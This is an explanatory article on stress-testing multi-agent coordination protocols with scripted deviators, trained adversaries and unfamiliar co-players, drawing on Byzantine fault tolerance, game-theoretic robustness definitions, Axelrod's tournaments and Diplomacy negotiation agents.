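# Stress-Testing Coordination Protocols Against Rule-Breaking, Adversarial and Unfamiliar Co-Players

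## What a coordination protocol is, and why success among its own followers proves little

A coordination protocol is a stated set of rules that several agents use to decide who does what. The rules may cover messages (announce a route before taking it), commitments (keep a delivery slot after accepting it), the order of turns, and sanctions for agents that break the other rules. People use traffic codes and irrigation rosters in this way, and similar rules can govern bargaining, scheduling or network sharing among AI agents. Stress-testing a protocol means placing its followers among participants that break the rules, look for ways to exploit them, or behave in ways the followers have never met, and then measuring the damage.

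Such tests become more necessary as agents meet unfamiliar agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect an organisation's agents to deal more often with outside agents, including unknown ones. From conversations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, they found that companies still rarely connect their agents by design. Much of the evidence on coordination protocols therefore comes from games and simulations.

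### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. It may be a robot, a game-playing program, or a large language model (a program that generates text) with access to software tools. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. An agent's co-players are the other agents in its system.

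An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action, often by assigning a probability to each available action. In much current work, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The reward is a score the agent receives as it acts, such as a point for each apple it collects. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays the same task repeatedly, at first almost at random, while a training algorithm adjusts those numbers so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The agent ends up with whatever behaviour led to high reward in the situations it met, including the co-players it met there.

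In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff, so whatever helps one helps the rest. In a mixed-motive game, their interests only partly overlap, and a player can sometimes gain at the others' expense.

### Keeping to one side of the road, and taking turns at the water

Drivers choosing a side of the road have almost purely common interests. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the standard model, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Left and right are equally good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats such equally good alternatives as typical of convention. It also traces to David Hume the idea that people keep to a convention because they expect others to do so. Once everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by driving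 on the left. A driver who learned the opposite rule is dangerous even without wishing anyone harm.

A shared water channel is different. Suppose two farms draw from a channel that can properly supply only one of them at a time. A farm that opens its gate alone gains 4 that day. If both open their gates, each gains 1, and a farm that keeps its gate shut gains nothing. The protocol is to alternate days, so each farm averages 2 a day when both comply. If one farm opens its gate every day while its neighbour keeps complying, the rule-breaker gains 4 on its own days and 1 on the neighbour's, an average of 2.5. The neighbour's average drops to 0.5, and the joint total falls from 4 a day to 3. If the neighbour also starts opening its gate every day, each farm averages 1. A farm therefore gains from breaking the protocol only while its neighbour keeps following it.

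Real irrigators face versions of this problem. Campenhout (2015) compared behaviour in an irrigation game with separate measurements of patience, and found that less patient irrigators were less likely to take turns receiving the largest share. Taking turns can be fair and efficient, but its benefits come only over time. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, groups could vote for an access rule, and most often chose rotation. Players who went first then took most of the water, and the groups' performance fell. These players do not seem to have broken any rule, because rotation fixed the order of access but, unlike the quota that other groups adopted, did not enforce equal shares.

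Some communities manage better, such as the irrigators in a passage from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* that Rosano reproduces on a personal website. They monitor one another without extra effort, because each wants the full use of their own turn. Ostrom adds that the people who draw on the resource also watch the guards, so if one safeguard fails, others remain. Turn-taking protocols that last usually have safeguards like these, which take effect only when somebody tries to cheat.

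### Why agents that trained together can fail with others

In a trial among compliant agents, no one takes water out of turn, so the trial never tests the rules for noticing or punishing theft. The protocol could reach the highest possible total payoff even if its sanctions were missing, too weak, or aimed at the wrong party.

Agents that learn together may also coordinate well only with each other. Suppose two agents learn the driving game together with no rule to guide them. At first, each picks a side at random. If by luck both pick the right somewhat more often, the right scores better for each of them, so they pick it more and more until both always do. A second pair, trained separately, may just as easily settle on the left. Both pairs now score a perfect 1, but an agent from one pair matched with an agent from the other scores 0, though neither has become any worse at what it learned.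 Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so a policy that works well with one set of co-players can become useless with a different set.

A written protocol resolves only the ambiguities it addresses. "Drive on the right" settles the side of the road for everyone who has the rule, but not how large a gap to leave, how long to wait at a junction or what a brief pause means. Agents that train together will fill in these details by adapting to one another's habits.

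Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how strong this fitting can be. They trained pairs of agents in laser tag, a game on a grid in which each player sees only part of the map and earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They repeated the whole training several times and changed nothing except the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's chance events. Then they compared the combined reward of agents from the same run with the combined reward of agents from different runs. (Researchers call the first kind of score self-play and the second cross-play.) On the simplest map, where the players could see nearly everything, partners from the same run averaged 30.44 and strangers 20.03. The proportional loss is

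(30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342,

or about 34%. On a map where the players could see less of what mattered, the loss reached 72%. These strangers had the same algorithm, the same game and the same amount of training.

Two other games on similar grids make the cause clearer. In one, agents collected apples, and in the other, both had to reach their destinations. Pairing strangers lowered scores by only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably, according to Lanctot and colleagues, because neither game required coordination. Laser tag has no written protocol and its players partly compete, so the percentages do not apply to any particular set of rules. But the results show that when agents trained together score highly, their scores can depend heavily on that shared training.

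Where interests conflict, agents may also fail to learn any defence. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on the group's average reward and others on their own individual rewards. In a game modelled on the stag hunt, where the best joint choice is risky for a player who makes it alone, two of the group-reward methods scored about as well in training as their self-interested versions. With unfamiliar co-players, the scores of these group-reward agents fell much closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had learned only to cooperate, because no co-player in training gave them a reason to learn anything else, so defectors could exploit them.

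### Where the practice came from

Testing a protocol against outsiders draws on methods from several fields. Distributed computing networks must keep working when some machines crash or send false messages, so their engineers learned to state in advance which faults a protocol should withstand. Machine-learning researchers test a system on examples held out from its training, and Leibo and colleagues use unfamiliar co-players in the same way. Game theory contributed tournaments between submitted strategies.

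The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournaments. For the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he asked specialists, most of them in game theory, for programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first.

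*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints and re-analyses the score table of the first tournament, which shows how much friendly trials leave out. Eight of the programs were "nice", meaning that they never defected first. Against one another they all scored between 594 and 602, where unbroken cooperation earns 600. Against Downing, a program that was not nice, the same eight scored between 158 and 601. Downing and one other program that was not nice largely determined the order in which the eight finished, with tit for tat on top. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs only with each other, tit for tat tied for last place.

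The result of the second tournament also depended on its field. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and replayed the event 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the replays, and it was hard to displace as long as the original entries made up most of the field. Programs in that field cooperated 75% of the time on average. Adding 209 more strategies pushed tit for tat out of the top 16. How well a set of rules scores always depends on the other players, so a tester has to choose them deliberately.

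### Scripted deviators, trained adversaries and unfamiliar co-players

A deviator is any co-player that breaks the protocol. A scripted deviator breaks it in a way that somebody wrote down beforehand. For example, it might open its gate on every third forbidden day, or promise to yield and then not yield. Its behaviour may depend on what others do, but it does not improve through training. Testing with a scripted deviator shows what happens when a participant breaks a specific rule in a specific way. Because the tester knows exactly which rule the script broke and when, they can fairly easily trace a bad result to its cause. However, the test covers only the violations that somebody thought of.

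A trained adversary can do part of that search. The tester freezes the compliant agents so that they stop learning, then trains a new policy against them, rewarding it for its own gain or for the harm it does. As Lanctot and colleagues explain, once the other players are fixed, finding the most profitable reply becomes an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. In the water example, the adversary might discover that the neighbour checks the channel only in the morning. The aim is to find out how much a determined opponent can gain or destroy. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" against the fixed co-players in their tests to estimate the highest attainable score. In some games, ordinary agents scored higher than these exploiters, because the fixed opponents were strong and learning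 to exploit them was hard.

An unfamiliar co-player is one that took no part in the tested agents' training. It may be cooperative, selfish or merely odd. The agents from separate runs of laser tag were unfamiliar to each other in this sense, and so is a careful driver from a country that drives on the other side of the road. Testing with unfamiliar co-players shows whether the agents' competence carries over to co-players they didn't train with. Scripted deviators and trained adversaries are usually unfamiliar to the tested agents too, so the categories overlap, but the tester uses each to find out something different.

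A protocol that works well with one sort of co-player may not work well with another, and a defence against cheats can harm well-meaning strangers. Suppose the farms adopt a rule that anyone who draws water out of turn loses access for a month. The rule may well stop a thief, but it will also cut off a newcomer whose clock runs an hour fast. Tit for tat has a milder form of this fault. It responds to accidental and deliberate defections in the same way, so a single accident can leave two copies of it retaliating in turn. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1% chance of flipping by accident, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat finished behind a more elaborate entry that it had beaten in the original tournament and that included a routine for escaping cycles of retaliation.

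## Stating what the protocol promises and how failure will be measured

Suppose six agents share a resource that yields one unit at every time step, for 60 steps. Their protocol has them take turns, so each agent gets every sixth step. An agent that claims the unit alone receives it. If two or more agents claim it, they collide and the unit is wasted. When all six comply, each collects 10 units and nothing is wasted.

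Calling this protocol robust could mean that no agent gains by claiming out of turn, that the other five keep their 10 units when one agent does so, or only that little of the resource is wasted. No experiment can refute the claim until the person making it chooses one of these meanings. A testable version would be: "If at most one agent claims steps that belong to others, in any pattern, each of the other five still collects at least 8 units." A single run in which a compliant agent collects 7 units would refute it.

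### Writing the threat model

In security engineering, a threat model states what opponents can do. For a coordination protocol, it should specify which actions count as compliance, how many agents may deviate, what the deviators know and see, and whether they adapt or work together.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define compliance as following the strategy that the designer recommends to each player. That strategy is the protocol, and anything else a player could do is a deviation. The turn-taking rule above does not meet this standard because it does not specify what an agent should do after a collision. Two agents could both follow it exactly and behave very differently once somebody cheats.

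Agents also differ in which violations they can notice. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which people back up files on one another's computers. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later signs and returns the wrong data, the two messages together prove misconduct. If it sends nothing, a third party cannot easily tell whether the computer stayed silent or the accuser is lying. Some protocols also let a computer send a timeout notice instead of passing on a request, and it is hard to prove that a given notice was unjustified. Someone running a simulation can find all of these violations in the logs, but the compliant agents cannot, so the threat model should record what those agents can observe.

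A limit on the number of deviators is meaningful only if each participant has one identity. In the backup system, a trusted authority controls who may join. Without that control, one person could join under many names (a Sybil attack), and a limit of one deviator in six would offer no protection.

A deviator that knows the roster can pick a victim and claim only that agent's ten steps, but it would have to guess if the agents secretly reshuffled the order every round. A deviator may also adapt, and the tester should say whether it learns before the test (against frozen agents) or during it. Deviators that work together can pool their knowledge, and one may accept a loss so that another gains.

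The rest of the claim concerns what the protocol still guarantees to compliant agents. The guarantee might be agreement on a plan, a minimum payoff, or something weaker, and the choice affects how many deviators a protocol can withstand.

### How many liars an agreement can survive

The best-known limit comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They wanted computers to agree even when a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system, and they pictured the computers as generals besieging a city, some of them traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Traitors may do anything, so these requirements don't depend on their motives.

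With three generals and one traitor, no method works. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, in which case the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander told him to. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

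The impossibility carries over to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3m generals withstand m traitors. Three generals could each simulate a third of that group. A single traitor among the three would control at most m of the simulated generals, so the method would also solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. With unsigned messages, a group of n therefore needs

n ≥ 3m + 1

to withstand m traitors.

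Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of his three values, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still holds two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and relay faithfully, so they end up with the same three values and make the same decision. This takes nine messages. Tolerating two traitors among seven generals takes another layer of relaying and 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. A tester should count the messages as part of what a protocol requires.

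Lamport and colleagues derive the one-third limit on traitors by assuming that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. They also let a traitor misreport what someone else told him. If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of traitors. With unsigned messages, getting the loyal lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of one another is as hard as getting them to agree exactly, so asking for less precision does not help.

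*IBGP* (Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem), by Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), describes a protocol that tolerates more malicious agents because it guarantees less than full agreement. It is meant for tasks such as predators hunting dangerous prey, where a few must attack together but the rest can stay away. The protocol must ensure that either at least k willing agents act or none does. Attackers can corrupt messages but not actions. They report that the protocol tolerates up to 50% malicious agents, whereas full agreement becomes infeasible above 33%.

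An attacker can defeat a simple vote on this task. For example, three agents might need to act together, with exactly three willing and a rule to act on four yes votes. If the attacker votes yes to only one willing agent, that agent counts four votes and acts, while the other two count three and do not act. The remedy is to repeat the vote for a random number of rounds. A split in one round makes everybody give up in the next, so the attacker succeeds only by causing a split in the final round, without knowing which round that will be. The guarantee holds with a confidence of one minus the probability of the most likely final round, which would be 95% if each of 20 rounds were equally likely to be the last. The threat model excludes attackers who can predict the final round, so the guarantee would not apply to them.

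In tests on simulated tasks, Mao and colleagues report a robustness percentage to judge whether performance holds up between training and testing. It was above 96% in seven of the eight settings but 51.5% in the eighth, a battle in the video game StarCraft with three benign agents and one attacker. The settings differ in more than the number of attackers, so the proportion of attackers alone does not predict how well the agents will do.

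Under the classical bound, the six agents sharing a resource can agree on a roster despite one liar, which requires at least four agents, but not in general despite two, which requires at least seven. Agents can still ignore the roster after agreeing on it. A promise about how much each agent ends up with needs definitions that refer to payoffs.

### Deviators with something to gain

The Byzantine approach treats every deviation as a fault and assumes a limit on the number of faults. That limit is hard to justify where every participant would benefit from cheating. Aiyer and colleagues' BAR model therefore divides participants into three classes: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine participants may do anything, because they are broken, malicious or pursuing an aim the designer did not foresee. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when doing so is against their interest.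 Rational participants deviate from it only when this increases their net benefit.

Their protocols allow at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants and assume that everyone else is rational, so they do not depend on altruists. In a dormitory of 500 students, one intended user group, up to 166 computers could be broken or hostile and the other 334 selfish. The model makes some convenient assumptions about the selfish participants, including that they comply when cheating would gain them nothing and that they do not collude. Anyone who colludes is treated as Byzantine and counts toward the (n − 2)/3 limit.

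The BAR model also separates two promises a designer can make. The stronger is that rational participants do best by following the protocol exactly, and the weaker is only that the service keeps its guarantees whatever profitable shortcuts those participants take. If a tester finds a profitable shortcut, the stronger promise has failed, but the weaker one may still hold.

Aiyer and colleagues want a proof that covers every strategy within the threat model, because a designer's own list of attacks may miss subtler ones. Such a proof requires exact knowledge of how compliant participants behave. When neural networks determine part of that behaviour, designers have to rely heavily on testing, which gives weaker assurance.

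Abraham and colleagues count selfish players and unpredictable players separately. They start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A group may still gain if its members change strategies together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives an example in which players choose 0 or 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, yet any two players do better if both switch to 1.

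Write σ for the protocol and u_i(σ) for what agent i earns when everyone follows it. The protocol is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k agents and every way τ of deviating together,

u_i(C plays τ, the rest play σ) ≤ u_i(σ) for every i in C.

No member of the coalition may come out ahead, even if other members lose. The 2006 paper defends this strictness on the grounds that one player may hijack, threaten or pay the others. In the turn-taking game, an agent could leave its steps to a partner, who would then collect 20 units while the first agent collected none. The pair's total would not change, but the partner's gain would violate 2-resilience. A tester who cares only about what a coalition takes from outsiders should instead measure the coalition's combined gain and state that this is the measure used.

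The second number concerns agents whose aims the designer has misjudged. The 2006 paper points to Gnutella, a file-sharing network. Sharing brought a user costs and no obvious benefit, so a rational user would not share. Almost 70% of users indeed shared nothing, but the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Some people apparently wanted something that the standard model left out. A protocol is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t agents and every behaviour τ,

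u_i(T plays τ, the rest play σ) ≥ u_i(σ) for every i outside T.

Resilience limits how much deviators can gain, and immunity limits how much their deviation can hurt everyone else. A protocol can have either property without the other. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes a bargaining game in which all players receive the highest possible payoff as long as everyone stays at the table. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, but the game is not even 1-immune, because a single departure can leave the remaining players worse off.

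A (k,t)-robust protocol is meant to provide both protections. The formula in the 2006 paper requires that a coalition of k agents gain nothing by deviating, whatever t other agents do. It restricts only the coalition's payoffs, although the surrounding text treats immunity as a special case. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) adds immunity as an explicit condition, which must hold even if the t agents share their private information. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a software tool for such equilibria, keeps the older formula but describes it as protecting bystanders too. A tester is safer writing out both inequalities than relying on the name.

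Few real protocols will satisfy either inequality exactly, and measurements are noisy. Abraham and colleagues therefore allow a version in which a coalition member can gain at most a small amount ε. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) similarly limits how much a compliant agent can lose from deviations to an amount r. The claim that the other five agents still collect at least 8 of their 10 units sets r at 2. It doesn't limit the deviator's gain, so a complete claim would also need a value for ε.

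### Measuring gain, loss and waste

These definitions lead to three measurements. The first is the payoff of the compliant agents, those that kept to the rules. The tester should report both its average and its minimum, because five agents with 8 units each have the same average as four with 10 and one with nothing. The second, deviation gain, is what the deviator earned minus what it would have earned by complying. The third, efficiency, is the total payoff of all agents, including deviators, divided by the greatest possible total. The tester should measure efficiency once with everyone complying and again with the deviators present.

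Suppose one of the six agents claims every step and the other five never yield. The deviator gets the unit on its own 10 steps. On the other 50, it collides with the rightful claimant and the unit is lost. Its payoff is 10, the same as if it had complied, so its gain is 0. Efficiency is 10/60, about 17%.

Suppose instead that each of the five gives up its turns after its first collision. The deviator collides once with each of them, wasting 5 units, and then has the resource to itself. It collects 55 units, for a gain of 45. Efficiency is 55/60, or about 92%.

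The unyielding rule looks far better when judged by deviation gain and far worse when judged by efficiency, but the five compliant agents receive nothing under either rule. In terms of immunity, each of them loses 10 units under both rules, and neither rule comes close to the promise of 8. The 92% efficiency consists entirely of units that went to the deviator.

A single deviator gains the most by claiming every step. It cannot collect more than 10 units from agents that never yield, because those agents claim all 50 of their own steps. Against agents that give up, it cannot collect more than 55, because it must collide with each one to drive it out. Efficiency can fall further than it does in these cases, since a deviator that wanted only to cause damage could leave its own steps unused and bring the total to zero under either rule.

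The rules rank differently again after an honest mistake. Making both parties to a collision give up their turns wastes the least against a persistent cheat, but the most after a single mistake. Suppose an agent takes its unit in the first step and then, through a clock error, claims the second step too. If nobody yields, the agents lose one unit, and efficiency is 59/60. If both parties give up their turns, the agent that made the mistake ends with 1 unit and its neighbour with none. The other four collect their usual 40, and efficiency falls to 41/60, or about 68%.

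A tester who tries many deviators has to choose between reporting the average and reporting the worst case. If nine out of ten deviators leave the compliant agents with 10 units each and the tenth leaves them with none, the average is 9 and the worst case is 0. The average suits deviations that arise by chance, if the tester weights them by how often they occur, while the worst case suits an opponent who can choose an attack. The worst result in a test only shows that outcomes can get at least that bad, but a trained adversary can bring the estimate closer to the true worst case.

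### What to compare the results with

The payoff under full compliance is the baseline for gains and losses. It is best measured with the actual agents rather than calculated from the rules, because trained agents may coordinate imperfectly even when none of them deviates. If the rules predict 10 units but six compliant agents average only 9, a payoff of 8 under attack is a loss of 1, not 2.

A second run, without the protocol, shows whether the rules help at all. The tester has to decide how agents would behave without them. If everyone claims every step, everyone gets nothing. If each agent claims at random with a probability of one in six, the chance that exactly one claims is

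6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ = 0.402,

so the group collects about 24.1 units in 60 steps, or 4.0 each. If one of them switches to claiming every step, it receives the unit whenever the other five are silent. It then collects 24.1 on average and the others collect nothing. In the presence of this deviator, the unyielding protocol wastes more than having no protocol does, but it also leaves the deviator with less than half as much.

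A central allocator shows the most that enforcement could achieve. If a trusted party controls the resource and ignores claims made out of turn, everyone receives 10 units whatever the deviator tries. The table compares the four arrangements when one agent claims every step. In the row without a protocol, the deviator's gain is relative to what it would get by claiming at random like the others.

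| What the other five agents do | Payoff of each | Deviator's payoff | Deviation gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep claiming their own steps | 0 | 10 | 0 | 17% |
| Give up after their first collision | 0 | 55 | 45 | 92% |
| Claim at random, with no protocol | 0 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 40% |
| Take turns under a central allocator | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

In game theory, the trusted party is often a mediator, who collects messages and returns advice but cannot force anyone to follow it. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out when agents can replace a mediator by talking among themselves. They always can if n is greater than 3k + 3t, where n is the number of agents, k the number who are selfish and t the number who may be malicious. With one of each, that means at least seven agents. Six are enough if the agents know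 one another's payoffs and have a punishment strategy, a joint response that leaves everyone worse off than keeping to the plan. Five are not enough in general, even under both conditions. But a mediator could not stop an agent from claiming every step, so a tester who reports results relative to a central allocator should state whether that allocator only advises or also controls access.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, make good use of reference points in a study that did not involve deviators. Six evaluators built on language models judged six designs for consensus protocols. When any evaluator could veto, the group accepted none of the designs. When the group averaged its scores and accepted anything at or above 0.6, it accepted all six. A protocol that the evaluators designed themselves accepted two, and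 after one revision it accepted three. Each procedure ran only once.

The study states that "no adversarial testing was performed" and that the protocol's resistance to manipulation and collusion is unknown. The designs under review had to tolerate faults in just under a third of their participants, but this requirement did not apply to the six evaluators voting on them.

The study's only outcome measure was the number of designs accepted, which would be a poor guide in an adversarial test because, under the averaging rule, an evaluator that gave every design full marks could only increase that number. Changing its score from 0 to 1 would raise a design's average by a sixth of a point, enough to lift a rejected design from 0.45 to about 0.62. To test for manipulation, the researchers would need designs they knew to be bad, a limit on how many of the six evaluators may lie, and a count of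 how often bad designs are still accepted.

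## Testing with agents scripted to break the rules

The easiest way to test a coordination protocol is to write a rule-breaking agent, or deviator, by hand and put it among compliant agents. The tester replaces k of the n agents with copies of the deviator, records every agent's payoff, and repeats this for every k from 0 to n. A plot of the payoffs against k shows how much damage a single deviator does, and whether the protocol weakens gradually or collapses as more are added.

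### Varying the number of deviators

In the earlier example, six agents share a resource for 60 steps under the rule that nobody yields after a collision. If two of them claim every step, nobody gets anything. An agent with a milder script claims its own step and the next one, where it always collides with that step's owner. An agent therefore gets its 10 units only if the agent just before it in the order complies.

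With k deviators, a compliant agent has five co-players, of whom 5 − k comply. The co-player just before it complies with probability (5 − k)/5, so the agent averages 2(5 − k) units. A deviator has 6 − k compliant co-players and averages 2(6 − k) units. The table gives these averages over every possible placement of the deviators, counting the first of the 60 steps as following the last.

| Deviators (k) | Payoff of each deviator | Payoff of each compliant agent | Efficiency |
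|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 83% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 17% |
| 6 | 0 | – | 0% |

In every row that contains both kinds of agent, the deviators earn 2 units more than the compliant agents. But the deviation gain is zero for every k, so no agent earns more by breaking the rule than it would by complying. When there are two deviators, for example, each earns 8. If one of them had complied, it would also have earned 8, because that is what compliant agents earn when there is one deviator (the row above). Deviators earn more than compliant agents only because a deviator isn't harmed by its own deviation.

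Economists and researchers on multi-agent learning plot this comparison as a Schelling diagram. As *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines it, the diagram has two curves, R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ). They give the payoff to one player for cooperating and for defecting when ℓ of the other players cooperate. If cooperating means following the protocol, the deviation gain is

R_d(ℓ) − R_c(ℓ + 1).

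If this is zero or less when all the others comply, a lone agent gains nothing by switching to that script. The diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition size, which is the smallest number of cooperators at which each does better than agents do when everybody defects. Two compliant agents are enough on average for the script that overruns by one step, but all six must comply for the script that claims everything. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of curves in its benchmark for language-model agents. In tasks too complicated to solve on paper, researchers estimate the curves from simulated games, as in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021).

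Average payoffs can hide the effect of the deviators' positions. Two overrunning deviators collect 10 units each if compliant agents separate them, but average 5 if one directly follows the other. A tester should therefore rotate the deviators through all the positions. The minimum payoff also matters, because even a single deviator leaves the agent after it with nothing, which breaks a guarantee of at least 8 units per agent.

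*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) runs the simplest version of this test, with one deviator, in a simulation of four identical countries. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, while all four share the benefit. When all four follow a fixed plan of equal effort, with climate damage at the medium setting, each scores −21.78 (scores are negative because they represent costs). When a script lowers one country's effort, that country's score rises by 0.09 to −21.69, each of the others' scores falls by 0.09 to −21.87, and the group's total falls from −87.12 to −87.32. Because the countries are identical, each has the same small incentive to deviate.

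### The case for scripts, and their blind spot

A scripted agent follows the same rule in every run, so a tester can change the protocol, repeat the test, and be fairly confident that the change caused any difference in the results. If the tester also writes down beforehand how a sound agent should respond, the test has a clear pass criterion.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) borrowed the idea of unit tests, small tests with known right answers, from software engineering. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. In some tests the partner stood still, acted at random or blocked access to an ingredient. An agent passed if it did the obvious thing, such as taking over the idle partner's work. None of the trained agents scored above 65%.

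The tests also showed that one training change made the agents more robust, though anyone looking only at average reward would have dropped it. When Knott and colleagues started practice games from situations in recorded human play, the agents generally did better on the tests, but their average reward with a separate set of partners stayed level or fell.

Two of their precautions also apply to testing protocols. They ran each test from several slightly different starting positions, because details that should not matter, such as where an object lies, can change what a trained agent does. They also tested a hand-designed planning program, which scored 95% on the tests that required a sensible response to the partner but no memory of its past behaviour. Its score made it unlikely that the trained agents failed because the tests were unreasonable.

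Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust, because scripts cover only the failures their author imagined. They found more cases to test by watching trained agents play, and by joining the games and behaving oddly. Training against a script also leaves agents open to exploitation. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents trained against a fixed adversary had exploitation scores of 1.8 to 2.2, compared with roughly 1.2 to 1.5 for agents trained against adversaries that learned.

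A tester can still cover many kinds of rule-breaking by varying when the script breaks a rule. In a study of the board game Diplomacy, one agent ignored its promises altogether, another broke them whenever that looked advantageous, and a third waited for the best moment to break them.

### Contracts in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to own most of the provinces marked as supply centres. All moves take effect at once, and a unit can support any other unit, including another player's. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give an example in which a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds, because they are equally strong, but red gets in if a second red unit supports the first from Picardy. Players therefore gain by planning moves together, although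 they are ultimately rivals and the rules don't oblige them to keep their word.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, began with agents that could play but not negotiate. One neural network supplied the agents' policy, and another, the value network, estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers trained both networks using records of human games and reinforcement learning. They then froze the networks and wrote procedures by hand for making agreements, breaking them and responding to a breach.

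They define a contract between players i and j as a pair of restricted action sets,

D = (R_i, R_j), with R_i ⊆ A_i and R_j ⊆ A_j.

A_i contains every action player i could legally take on the coming turn, and R_i contains only those the contract still allows. Player i breaks the contract by taking an action that is in A_i but not in R_i. In one example, the red player may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while the green player must move a unit from Brest to Gascony. A program can therefore tell from the moves alone whether anyone has broken the contract.

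An agent that keeps its contracts sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. For example, if its policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a contract rules out the first, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. The agent samples candidate moves from this restricted policy, simulates how the turn might go, and plays the candidate with the highest estimated value.

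Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols for reaching contracts. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract two players can make is a peace. It forbids each player to attack provinces the other occupies, to enter or hold supply centres the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. The peace takes effect only if both propose it. To decide whether to propose, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the peace and compares its estimated chances of winning. An agent at peace with several players must respect all the restrictions at once.

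The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed plans. Each agent may first offer every other agent one contract, which sets out what all the units of both players will do. Each agent then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and a deal exists only if both parties pick the same one. An agent may also indicate that it would accept either its own offer to a partner or that partner's offer to it. A greedy offer is likely to fail because the other side can choose a contract with somebody else.

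The agents therefore look for balanced deals using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard concept in game theory, which selects the contract that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises their chances to 16% and 11% has a product of 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13% has a product of 3 × 3 = 9. The agents would prefer the second contract, even though the first adds more in total. They can only estimate these quantities from samples, because there are between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of moves for all the players' units each turn. They also adjust the no-deal figures for the deals each side might reach with others.

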